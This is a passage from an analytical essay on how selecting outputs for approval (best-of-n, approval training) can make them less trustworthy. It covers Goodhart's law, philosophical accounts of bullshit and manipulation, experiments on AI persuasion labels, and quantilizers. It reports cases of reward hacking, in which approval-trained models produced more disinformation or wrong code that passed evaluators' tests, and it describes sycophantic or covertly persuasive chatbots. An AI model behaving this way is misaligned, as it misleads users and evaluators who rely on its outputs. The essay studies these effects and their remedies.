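The selection in Hackenburg's study would justify much less doubt. Someone who knew that a claim came from the most persuasive of 12 replies should lower their confidence in it by only about two points. The effect is easier to see across a whole conversation, especially when selection is combined with other methods. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, with every method taken into account, the model made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or six or seven per conversation. The average conversation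 had 5.6 claims, of which roughly one was inaccurate.

An average from one model can also mislead readers about another. Training on approval tripled disinformation in Qwen's posts, but a reader who therefore trusted Llama's posts less after the same training would have been wrong. Before trusting a particular output less, the reader would need evidence about the model that produced it and the audience that model had learned to please.

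Some problems don't show up in a single output. One answer that recommends Coca-Cola looks harmless, and may well be a good answer that deserves its approval. Only someone who compared many answers could discover that selection had made the recommendation more common. Judging one answer by what it says offers no obvious way to detect this.

A reader can often check a program by running the full set of tests. The result shows whether the program is correct by the standard Wen and colleagues used, whichever model wrote it. An evaluator with ten minutes can't run the full set. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the approval-trained model could pass all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. Passing three tests is therefore weaker evidence that a program works if it came from the approval-trained model, even if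 it looks as good to the evaluator as one from the untrained model.

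## Whether the suspicion makes sense where there is no answer key

The process view looks especially useful for questions with no answer key, such as whether a better-looking bridge is worth the extra money. No test can settle that question the way a full set of tests can settle whether a program works, and it has no true label like those researchers rely on when they attack image classifiers. If a draft is suspect simply because residents picked it out of 1,000, the council can flag it without first deciding what a good draft would be.

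### Three things quality could mean

Suppose the winning draft says the town should pay extra for a stone-faced bridge because the view along the river matters more than the savings. There are at least three accounts of what would make this good advice.

One is *independent quality*. Realists about value, such as Enoch, would say that the view is or isn't worth the money regardless of what anyone thinks, so every resident could approve of the stone bridge and be wrong.

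Another is *considered approval*, meaning what residents would approve under better conditions, perhaps after seeing accurate figures, hearing the best case for a plain bridge and taking a week to think. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* discusses "idealizing subjectivism", a general theory of this kind in which what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. Carlsmith has treated the theory as a best guess but worries that it is circular and leaves too much undetermined.

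Both problems can arise with the bridge. Someone has to say which conditions are better. Saying that people in them see more clearly what is worth having relies on independent quality again. If the conditions are better because residents approve of them, then residents are using their present approval to choose the conditions that were supposed to correct it. Residents who walk along the river before studying the town's accounts may also reach a different verdict from those who study the accounts first, and neither order is obviously right.

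The third account is *actual approval*. Whether the stone bridge is worth the money depends only on whether residents approve of it. This account is most plausible for matters of taste. As the philosopher Kirwin observes, if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another prefers peanut butter, it would seem strange to insist that one of them is mistaken.

It is much less attractive for morality. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) criticises a naive relativism on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. Nobody's moral attitudes could then be mistaken, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection would have no point. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch notes that even philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all our actual responses and instead privilege some of them.

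### What approval has to drift away from

Goodhart's law describes a gap between a measure and a goal. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, say it is often appropriate to think of a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour, as a proxy for the true objective rather than its definition. Optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point makes performance on the true objective worse. If the reward function defined the objective, no such point could exist, because raising the reward would always improve performance on the objective.

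The same is true of the panel. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.9, the panel overrated the best of 1,000 drafts by 0.32 on average. If quality is just the panel's approval, the panel can't overrate anything, so the difference would be zero even for the best of a billion drafts.

Someone who equates quality with actual approval can't use Goodhart's law to argue against the residents' favourite. On that view, by selecting it for approval, the panel selected it for quality.

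Several related complaints still make sense, because each compares the panel's approval with something else. A reward model may predict the residents' approval badly. A panel of five may not share the rest of the town's tastes. People may love the description of a bridge but hate the bridge itself. And someone who says that residents would be furious if they knew how a firm had tested the wording on them is appealing to considered approval, the approval residents would give under better conditions, such as knowing how the draft reached them.

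The quantity that a proxy departs from doesn't have to be the truth about value. In *Goodhart*, the last essay of a sequence on AI systems that learn human values, Charlie Steiner argues that a person has no unique set of True Values for an AI to discover. Working out what someone wants requires a model of that person, and several models may fit the facts acceptably. Steiner uses "Absolute Goodhart" for the usual picture, in which a proxy departs from fixed True Values, and "Relative Goodhart" for the alternative, in which sets of inferred values depart from one another.

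We could infer how much residents care about the river view from their votes, what they pay for houses that overlook the water, or their survey answers. The three estimates might roughly agree about ordinary bridges. If we then searched for the bridge design with the highest predicted vote, we might find one on which the estimates disagree wildly. We could notice the disagreement without knowing which estimate was right, or whether any of them was.

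In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggested that people implicitly trust their own future preferences in strange new situations because they have no alternative. Steiner wouldn't trust his own evaluations in such situations, certainly not if someone had chosen the situations because his evaluations of them would be weird. His position is very close to the process view, even though he doesn't believe in an answer key.

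Steiner doesn't expect to find a wonderful world among the cases where the models conflict. He thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down there, and that this is bad. He doesn't prove this judgement, but it would be a reason for caution even when nobody could identify the right answer. However, it applies only where reasonable models of the residents conflict. If their votes, spending and survey answers all favour the stone bridge, Steiner has no reason to object to the draft for having won a contest.

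Steiner also thinks it is fine for people to want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, even if they have no deep justification for wanting it. Residents might similarly want advice from someone who had weighed the view against the cost, and feel cheated by a text that had merely won a contest, even if they liked the advice and the text equally. Their complaint would be about the process, and several philosophers have tried to pinpoint what is wrong with such a process.

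### Indifference to the truth

Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, takes the essence of bullshit to be indifference to how things really are. In his main example, Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt finds this absurdly intolerant if it really happened, but he thinks the objection is clearly that Pascal wasn't even trying to get the description right, not that she had lied or made a mistake.

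Under this definition, bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and flawed only in how it was made. Bullshit can also take great care to produce. Frankfurt describes craftsmen in advertising, public relations and politics who use market research and opinion polls to get every word right. A firm that tests 1,000 drafts on a panel and sends out the favourite does much the same, and it can do so without asking whether the draft is correct.

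A draft that was chosen for its appeal but gets everything right is a difficult case for this suspicion. A perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless once people know it is forged, because its value depends on who issued it. But a correct calculation is still correct even if it was chosen for its appeal, so the comparison with a counterfeit works best for the parts of a report that readers take on trust.

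Value judgements may often belong with those parts. A councillor who can't decide how much the view is worth might reasonably defer to someone who has thought hard about it. If the text only imitates such thinking, the councillor has in a sense been misled, even if nobody can say whether its conclusion is right. A councillor who only wants a list of considerations to weigh personally loses nothing by the imitation.

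Prospect's *It’s all bullshit* (2025) recounts the philosopher G. A. Cohen's dispute with Frankfurt. Cohen, whose Oxford training was one of White's examples, argued in 2002 that the product matters, not the process, because honest and conscientious people can produce writing that nobody could ever make clear. Frankfurt asked what counts as clear, since a text that seems absurd at first may be original and complex, and later scholars may make sense of it.

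In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen accepts that there are two kinds of bullshit. Frankfurt's kind is insincere talk, which is bullshit because it comes from something like bluffing. Cohen's kind is nonsense, whatever the speaker was thinking. This division seems right, but neither kind quite gives the council what it wants. To recognise Cohen's kind, the council needs a standard for judging the text, and it may not have one for value judgements. It can recognise Frankfurt's kind without such a standard, but will then know only that the author didn't care about the truth, and the advice may still be good.

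### Influence that gives good reasons by accident

Gorin (2014) makes a similar point in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, where he argues that someone can manipulate people using only good reasons and sound arguments. Many philosophers who write about manipulation had held that manipulators always bypass or subvert the reason of the people they influence.

In one of Gorin's cases, Candidate Green is running for president solely to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and knows she would lose if she said so. She asks polling experts which other policies are popular, argues persuasively for those and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the correct ones, so the people who vote for her have good reasons and act on them. He still thinks she manipulated them, because she chose her platform strictly for its popularity. Claudia Mills had earlier described manipulators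 as people who use reasons as causal levers, for whom a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that such people will also use good reasons when those work just as well.

In later work Gorin defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) objects that there are many notions of a reason, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective ones, and that the definition is hard to evaluate until someone says which it uses. The council would face the same difficulty, because it would have to know whether a fine view is a reason to spend money, and how strong a reason, to find out whether the stone-bridge draft tracks reasons.

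Michael Klenk's definition avoids some of this, because it concerns what the manipulator ignores. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, an action is manipulative if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

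Parents may know that an early night is good for a small child and still choose whatever gets the child into bed over explaining why sleep matters. Klenk counts this as manipulation because the parents care whether the child has a reason to go to bed, but not whether their method reveals it. He also suspects that it is often permissible. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats faulty thinking or feeling as a side effect of manipulation, whereas some other accounts make it the manipulator's aim.

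Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames this the "indifference view", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. He also extends it to systems that have no intentions. A video site's recommender picks the next video because it will keep people watching, and an aim of revealing reasons to them plays no part in the choice. Best-of-n with a scorer that predicts approval looks like another example.

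It isn't so clear that the residents' panel is one. If residents like drafts that give them good reasons, those reasons help explain why the winner won, even though the procedure used only scores. The council could test this by weakening a draft's reasons while keeping its polish, but that would show what the residents responded to, not what the contest was for. Klenk acknowledges that one remaining challenge is recognising manipulation without counting too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

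The hardest case for all three philosophers is a person who influences others with good reasons but doesn't care whether the reasons are good. Klenk imagines a political trickster who discovers that voters are rational and fully informed. The trickster would switch to good arguments, but Klenk thinks this would still be manipulation, because the trickster would care only about what worked.

The trickster may deserve that verdict, but the voters have heard good arguments and would be foolish to discard them. The arguments are good because these voters wouldn't have accepted worse ones, and someone who cares only about approval will supply reasons about as good as the audience demands. So to conclude that the recommendation is doubtful because its author was indifferent, the council must also believe that this audience approves of poor reasons. To support that belief, it needs some account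 of what makes a reason good, apart from whether the audience approves of it.

Another of Gorin's cases shows what indifference can justify without an answer key. A man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he first gives you sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified claims. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later discover the plan in his journal, you will be justified in feeling manipulated. You will have no reason to give up the beliefs you checked, though you would be wise not to trust his next letter. Similarly, a council that learns of a firm's indifference can justifiably complain and read the firm's future reports more warily before it has settled anything about the merits of stone.

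### Showing the output to fresh evaluators

The council can also test whether people who had no part in choosing the winning draft approve of it as much as those who chose it. Statisticians check for overfitting in a similar way, by trying a formula on held-out data that played no part in choosing it. The council can do this with people by dividing a random sample of residents into two groups of five. The first group gives each of the 1,000 drafts a score out of 100, and the highest-scoring draft wins. The second group then scores the winner, mixed in with a few random drafts so that nobody can tell which one won. The drop from the first score to the second estimates how much of the winner's approval was peculiar to the first group.

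Some invented numbers show what to expect. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the two groups' scores for the same draft have a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,000 averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so on average the winner scores

50 + 3.24 × 10 = 82.4 with the group that chose it, and

50 + 0.5 × 32.4 = 66.2 with the fresh group.

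The council measured a 16.2-point fall in approval without defining a good bridge. A draft picked at random would show no fall on average.

A fall of this size isn't a sign of trickery or of harm done by the contest. The best of only ten drafts would average 65.4 with the first group and 57.7 with the fresh group, a fall of 7.7 points. With 1,000 drafts, the fall roughly doubles to 16.2 points, but the fresh group's approval rises to 66.2. The council should worry if winners do much worse with fresh evaluators than the correlation predicts, or if the fresh group's approval drops as the number of drafts grows. Either would suggest that the search has begun to find drafts that suit the quirks of five particular people.

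One winner isn't enough to measure the average fall in score, because the fresh group's scores for individual winners would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging over 30 separate contests would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points. To judge a single draft, the council can use the fresh group's score, as long as it doesn't keep sending drafts until that group likes one.

Larger groups would make the fall smaller. If groups disagree only because individual tastes differ, then with 50 people in each group the winner's score would fall only from about 74 to 72. The council might find this reassuring, but larger groups average out only the errors that differ from one resident to the next.

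### Errors that both groups share

In the example with groups of five, half the variation in scores comes from what the two groups have in common. That common half could reflect quality or a mistake that everyone in the town makes. The table shows three possible towns, with quality on the same scale as the scores and an average draft at 50.

| What the groups' common taste reflects | First group's score | Fresh group's score | Winner's average quality |
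|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 82.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Quality and a shared error equally | 82.4 | 66.2 | 58.1 |
| A shared error only | 82.4 | 66.2 | 50.0 |

The test gives the same result in all three towns. In the last town, the winning draft is no better than one picked at random, yet a new group of residents likes it much more than an average draft.

When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the preferences of Chatbot Arena's visitors, a separate group of readers also approved of more of its answers, although correctness barely changed. The disputed code may make the size of that rise unrepresentative, but the result shows that higher approval can carry over to new people without a similar gain in quality. Even different kinds of evaluators can share an error, since the pictures that Elsayed and colleagues altered to mislead vision models also influenced people.

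The council could ask people less like the first group, such as engineers, residents of another town, or the same residents a year later. They would probably share fewer of the first group's errors, but a fall in approval would be harder to interpret, because people from another town may dislike the local stone for reasons that needn't matter to the town's own residents.

How the council should interpret the result depends on what it means by quality. If it means the residents' actual approval, it only needs to ask more residents. A large enough sample would settle the matter, because the whole town couldn't be wrong by that standard. If it means considered approval, the second group should have accurate figures, more time and the best case for a plain bridge. A fall in approval would then be evidence of the gap that concerns proponents of the process view, to the extent that the council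 can create the right conditions.

If an output's quality doesn't depend on whether evaluators like it, new evaluators only provide more evidence about that quality, and adding more of them helps only if they make different mistakes. If everyone in the region grew up admiring stone bridges, a new panel from there may like the draft just as much as the first one did, whether or not the view is worth the money.

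## How much suspicion is warranted and how to act on it

If winning approval makes an output suspect, almost every output is suspect. Publishers bring out the books they expect people to buy, journals print the articles that reviewers liked, lecturers drop the examples that bored last year's students, and advertisers keep the slogans that sold. Even the engineer's bridge report would be suspect. The council probably hired the engineer because earlier clients were satisfied, and the engineer learned from textbooks that teachers had preferred to others.

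In a 2011 article, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved largely to help people persuade others and assess what others tell them, not to help a lone thinker reach the truth. If they are right, even an argument that a councillor works out in private comes from an ability that evolved partly because it persuaded audiences. But being equally suspicious of every argument for this reason gives the council no grounds to trust one bridge report less than another.

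But Mercier and Sperber's theory doesn't imply that arguments are worthless. Listeners who could tell good arguments from bad ones would have benefited, and persuaders facing such listeners would often have needed good arguments.

Selection also shapes the case for suspicion. The essays that make it are widely read because readers found them convincing, and their examples are repeated because they are memorable. The bounty on cobras, for example, is often used to illustrate Goodhart's law, although Manheim and Garrabrant present it only as supposed history. Such selection doesn't make the case wrong, but readers who accept it should be warier of its stories than of its arithmetic, which anyone can redo.

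In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warns against using the idea as a "Fully General Counterargument", one that could dismiss any evidence we dislike. He worries more about people who are new to an argument and hear only one side than about people who already know the subject. He suggests that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes.

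### What should raise or lower the suspicion

The objection that every output is selected somehow works against suspecting all outputs equally, but not against suspicion that varies with how the output was selected. Four features of the selection process matter most.

The more candidates a search considers, the more chances it has to select one that the evaluator overrates. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with noise in a quarter of the preference labels, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree. In that experiment, best-of-n made results worse once there were more than 16 candidates.

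Suspicion is also warranted when a writer was free to reword a single claim. In the earlier example, 100 attempts at wording the claim made a convincing text almost worthless as evidence.

The share of the output that nobody checks matters too, and it interacts with the number of attempts. Suppose a report's conclusion rests on ten claims, and a firm arguing for the wrong conclusion has to make one of them false. The council always checks the same eight. A draft with the false claim in a random place gets past the council 20 per cent of the time. If the firm writes ten such drafts and tries them on people who check the same eight claims, the chance that at least one gets through is

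1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

If the council checks all ten claims, extra drafts don't help the firm. They don't help much if the council chooses its eight claims at random after the report arrives, because the firm can't test its drafts against a selection the council hasn't made yet. The council then has a 20 per cent chance of missing the false claim, however many drafts the firm wrote.

An output deserves less suspicion when someone else is searching just as hard for its faults. Yudkowsky says most courts rest on the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that between them they will bring out all the evidence. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. He is less hopeful about questions with many sides, where the right answer may be one that neither arguer supports. The rival also has to gain from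 exposing the fault. Two construction firms competing for the same contract might attack each other's prices, but neither has a reason to tell the council that the old bridge could be repaired.

### A paper, an advertisement and a chatbot's reply

The results in a peer-reviewed paper have usually been selected in ways its readers can't see. Researchers who run 20 independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one result that passes the usual 5 per cent threshold. If they report only that one, reviewers can't tell it from a genuine finding. Reviewers also rarely repeat the measurements, so much of the paper goes unchecked at first. But other researchers can build a reputation by finding what the reviewers missed, such as the bugs critics found in the code of Wen and colleagues' experiment. A new and surprising result therefore warrants a fair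 amount of suspicion, but much less once several rival groups have tried and failed to overturn it.

An advertisement that a company has tested in many versions warrants suspicion by almost every criterion. The company chose the conclusion in advance, every version supports it, and the company keeps whichever version sells best. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about the product from the advertisement's appeal. The stated price and weight are still useful, because the buyer can check them and competitors have a reason to complain if they are false.

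Buyers can't count on noticing that someone has persuaded them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a large shopping experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot that tried to sell them particular products. These participants were as likely to stand by their choices afterwards as those who weren't actively persuaded.

How suspicious to be of a chatbot's reply depends on the question. If someone asks which year a bridge opened, the chatbot could have given any year and the user can look up the answer, so it matters little that training favoured replies people like. If they ask whether they were right to leave a friend out of a party, the same model's reply deserves much more suspicion, because the user is both its judge and the person it may flatter, there is little to look up, and nobody speaks for the friend. The user could ask the chatbot to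 argue the friend's side as strongly as it can. This supplies some of the missing opposition, although both sides then come from one source and may share its errors.

### Reporting how hard someone searched

Readers can't apply this scale without knowing how many candidates there were, and the simplest remedy is to tell them. A firm could state that it tested 100 wordings and that six convinced its test readers, and a laboratory could list every analysis it ran. Researchers already do something similar when they register their plans before collecting data. Orchinik and Rand (2026) also state in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that their two experiments are the only ones their team has run on the subject, so readers needn't wonder about unsuccessful ones that went unpublished.

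This doesn't reduce quality, because the output stays the same. But people with the most to hide have the least reason to report it. In theory, sceptical readers could solve this without any rule. If the council assumed that a silent firm had tried an average number of wordings, every firm that had tried fewer would want to say so. The firms still silent would then have tried more than average, so the council would think less of them, and those among them that had tried the fewest would report too. This would continue until only the firms that had tried the most had nothing to gain by reporting.

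*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, so those who withheld information seem to have anticipated this mistake. Voluntary reporting is therefore unlikely to be enough.

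### Whether people correct for what they don't see

Reporting a selection process helps only if people use the information. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether they do. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average. Each saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. To make sure they understood this rule, participants had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

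In one round, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The average of these four is 130. But the two hidden numbers must both be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate is

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

A control group of 38 people saw the two 70s on the screen and answered 109.8 on average. The 74 people who had to work out the 70s themselves answered 119.4 on average, about halfway to the naive answer. Selection raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6 over all eight rounds, on a scale where 0 means a full correction and 1 means none.

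The average doesn't show how participants split. For 60 per cent of them, the most typical response was either exactly right or a plain average of the visible numbers. Feedback on six earlier rounds didn't help. Many people still averaged only the visible numbers when the computer hid the others at random, so the difficulty wasn't only in reasoning about selection. Enke concludes that people often didn't think of the hidden numbers at all. An on-screen reminder to think about them cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that a councillor would do well to ask what was in the other 999 drafts before reading the winner.

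### What labels on AI-written persuasion do

The best-known proposal for AI is to label its output, but a label that only names the author gives no information about how the output was selected. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups.

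Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. Just before then, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of such a notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to argue for it using facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Attitudes moved towards the policy by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label gave almost no one new information, because at least 98 per cent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

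A third group saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points. This disclosure is much closer to what matters under the process view, because it revealed that the chatbot's conclusion was fixed before the conversation began.

Orchinik and Rand got a similar result with a less specific warning. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model that was instructed to change their minds. Some had first read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. The warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48 per cent. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference, and trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly.

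Warnings did less when the chatbot took the user's side. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a model instructed to treat their actions as justified. A banner stating that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less and think it less objective, but didn't reliably change how right they believed they were or whether they meant to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people still felt understood despite the warning, and that they may accept that flattery works on others but not on themselves. Explicit labels also seem to have done little in the shopping experiment. When the researchers finally explained what had happened, sales fell by 5.0 percentage points in the group that had seen the labels,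 about the same as in the groups that hadn't.

Halving the effect isn't obviously the right discount. When a chatbot argues for whichever side it is given, its position isn't evidence that the position is right, but its facts may be true and new to the reader, and those should count. In the UK experiment, the estimated effect of disclosure went in the same direction for all 60 policies, so campaigns with a good case probably lost influence too. These experiments don't show whether people discounted weak arguments more than strong ones, as a careful reader would. Orchinik and Rand leave this question for future work. Nor did anyone tell participants how many versions of a message had competed, so the effect of disclosing that number is unknown.

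### Accepting the first draft that is good enough

Some remedies change the selection itself, so they don't depend on readers. The council could decide in advance what an adequate report must contain, read the drafts in random order and accept the first that qualifies. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice *satisficing*. Armstrong gave similar advice about choosing among possible worlds.

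In the earlier bell-curve example, where approval and quality had a correlation of 0.9, the best of 1,000 drafts had an average quality of 2.92 standard deviations above the mean. If only one draft in 100 clears the bar, the first to clear it averages 2.40. The council gives up about half a standard deviation of quality but reads about 100 drafts instead of 1,000.

The method works less well if the author knows where the bar is and writes to clear it. A reader of *when to use quantilization*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If pay keeps rising with the scores, every teacher has a reason to drill pupils for the test. If there is only a pass mark, good teachers who care about learning can expect to pass without drilling, though bad teachers will still drill. According to a reply, this may not hold if all the teachers exploit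 the test as far as they can. A powerful AI raises a similar problem, because searching for the highest score is also a very effective way to reach a modest one.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact version of the idea. Her *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The pool might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer would choose at random among the ten highest-rated of the 1,000 bridge drafts. Accepting the first draft above a bar has the same effect if the drafts arrive in random order and a fraction q of the pool clears the bar.

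The attraction is a limit on harm that holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. Let D(a) be the probability of drawing output a from the pool. The quantilizer never picks anything outside the top fraction q, and it scales up the probabilities inside that fraction so that they add up to 1. Its probability of picking a is therefore at most

D(a) / q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses this fact as the starting point for Taylor's guarantee. Let c(a) be the hidden harm done by output a, which is never less than zero. Multiplying each output's harm by its probability and adding up gives

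expected harm ≤ sum of c(a) × D(a) / q = (1/q) × expected harm of a random draw from the pool.

When a draft is drawn from the top 1 per cent of the pool (q = 0.01), its expected harm is at most 100 times that of a random draw. If acting on a random draft would waste £2,000 on average, acting on one from the top 1 per cent would waste at most £200,000 on average. This limit is reassuring only if the pool was fairly harmless.

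The table compares several rules in two of the earlier examples: the bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, and the pool whose top 0.1 per cent of drafts share a hidden flaw that takes 15 points off each draft.

| Rule | Average quality, bell curve | Average quality, hidden flaw | Most that expected harm can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Random draft from the top 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 10 |
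| Random draft from the top 1% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Best of 100 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 100 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.9 | −6.2 | 1,000 |

The hidden flaw is a case where the limit is reached exactly. It takes 15 points off any draft that has it. One in 1,000 drafts has it, so it lowers the overall average by 0.015 points. In the top 1 per cent, one in ten drafts has it, so it lowers the average there by 1.5 points, which is 100 times as much.

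Best-of-n also has a limit, because drawing n candidates can make any one output at most n times as likely to be chosen. The best of 100 therefore has the same worst-case multiple as a random pick from the top 1 per cent, but scores slightly lower. This fits another of Taylor's results, that quantilizing achieves the highest score among all rules with the same limit. A panel choosing among 1,000 drafts is already under a limit, though a loose one. A search that always finds the highest-scoring possible output has no such limit, since a person might almost never have written that output.

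Developers have also tried a softer form of best-of-n, which draws a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones better odds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a setting that adjusts this method from purely random choice to ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into actions, with 75 candidates at a time. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations, and the improvement was modest.

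### When the guarantee fails

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the score may miss harms but not unlimited benefits. Carey shows that if hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either taking the top-scoring action or imitating the pool gives a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Repeated choices weaken the limit quickly. Suppose a model writes a report of 20 paragraphs and picks each from the top 10 per cent of candidates. A given combination of paragraphs could then be up to 10^20 times as likely as if the model had picked from all the candidates, and a misleading impression may depend on such a combination. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

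Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to get out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning. The third was a pinball game that a player could exploit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers imitated only the higher-scoring attempts by human players.

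In all three tasks, the approximate quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the score. They clearly beat plain imitation of all the human attempts only in the hopping task, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of attempts. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey points out that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while these systems had only a sample of human play and imitated it imperfectly.

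The result also depends on the pool. If a construction firm wrote all 1,000 drafts in favour of replacement, picking at random from the best ten would still give the council a case for replacement. Training on approval has already changed the pool that a chatbot's replies come from, so the limit applies only relative to that changed pool. Developers could restore a limit relative to the earlier pool by drawing candidates from the model as it was before that training, but they would lose whatever the training had improved.
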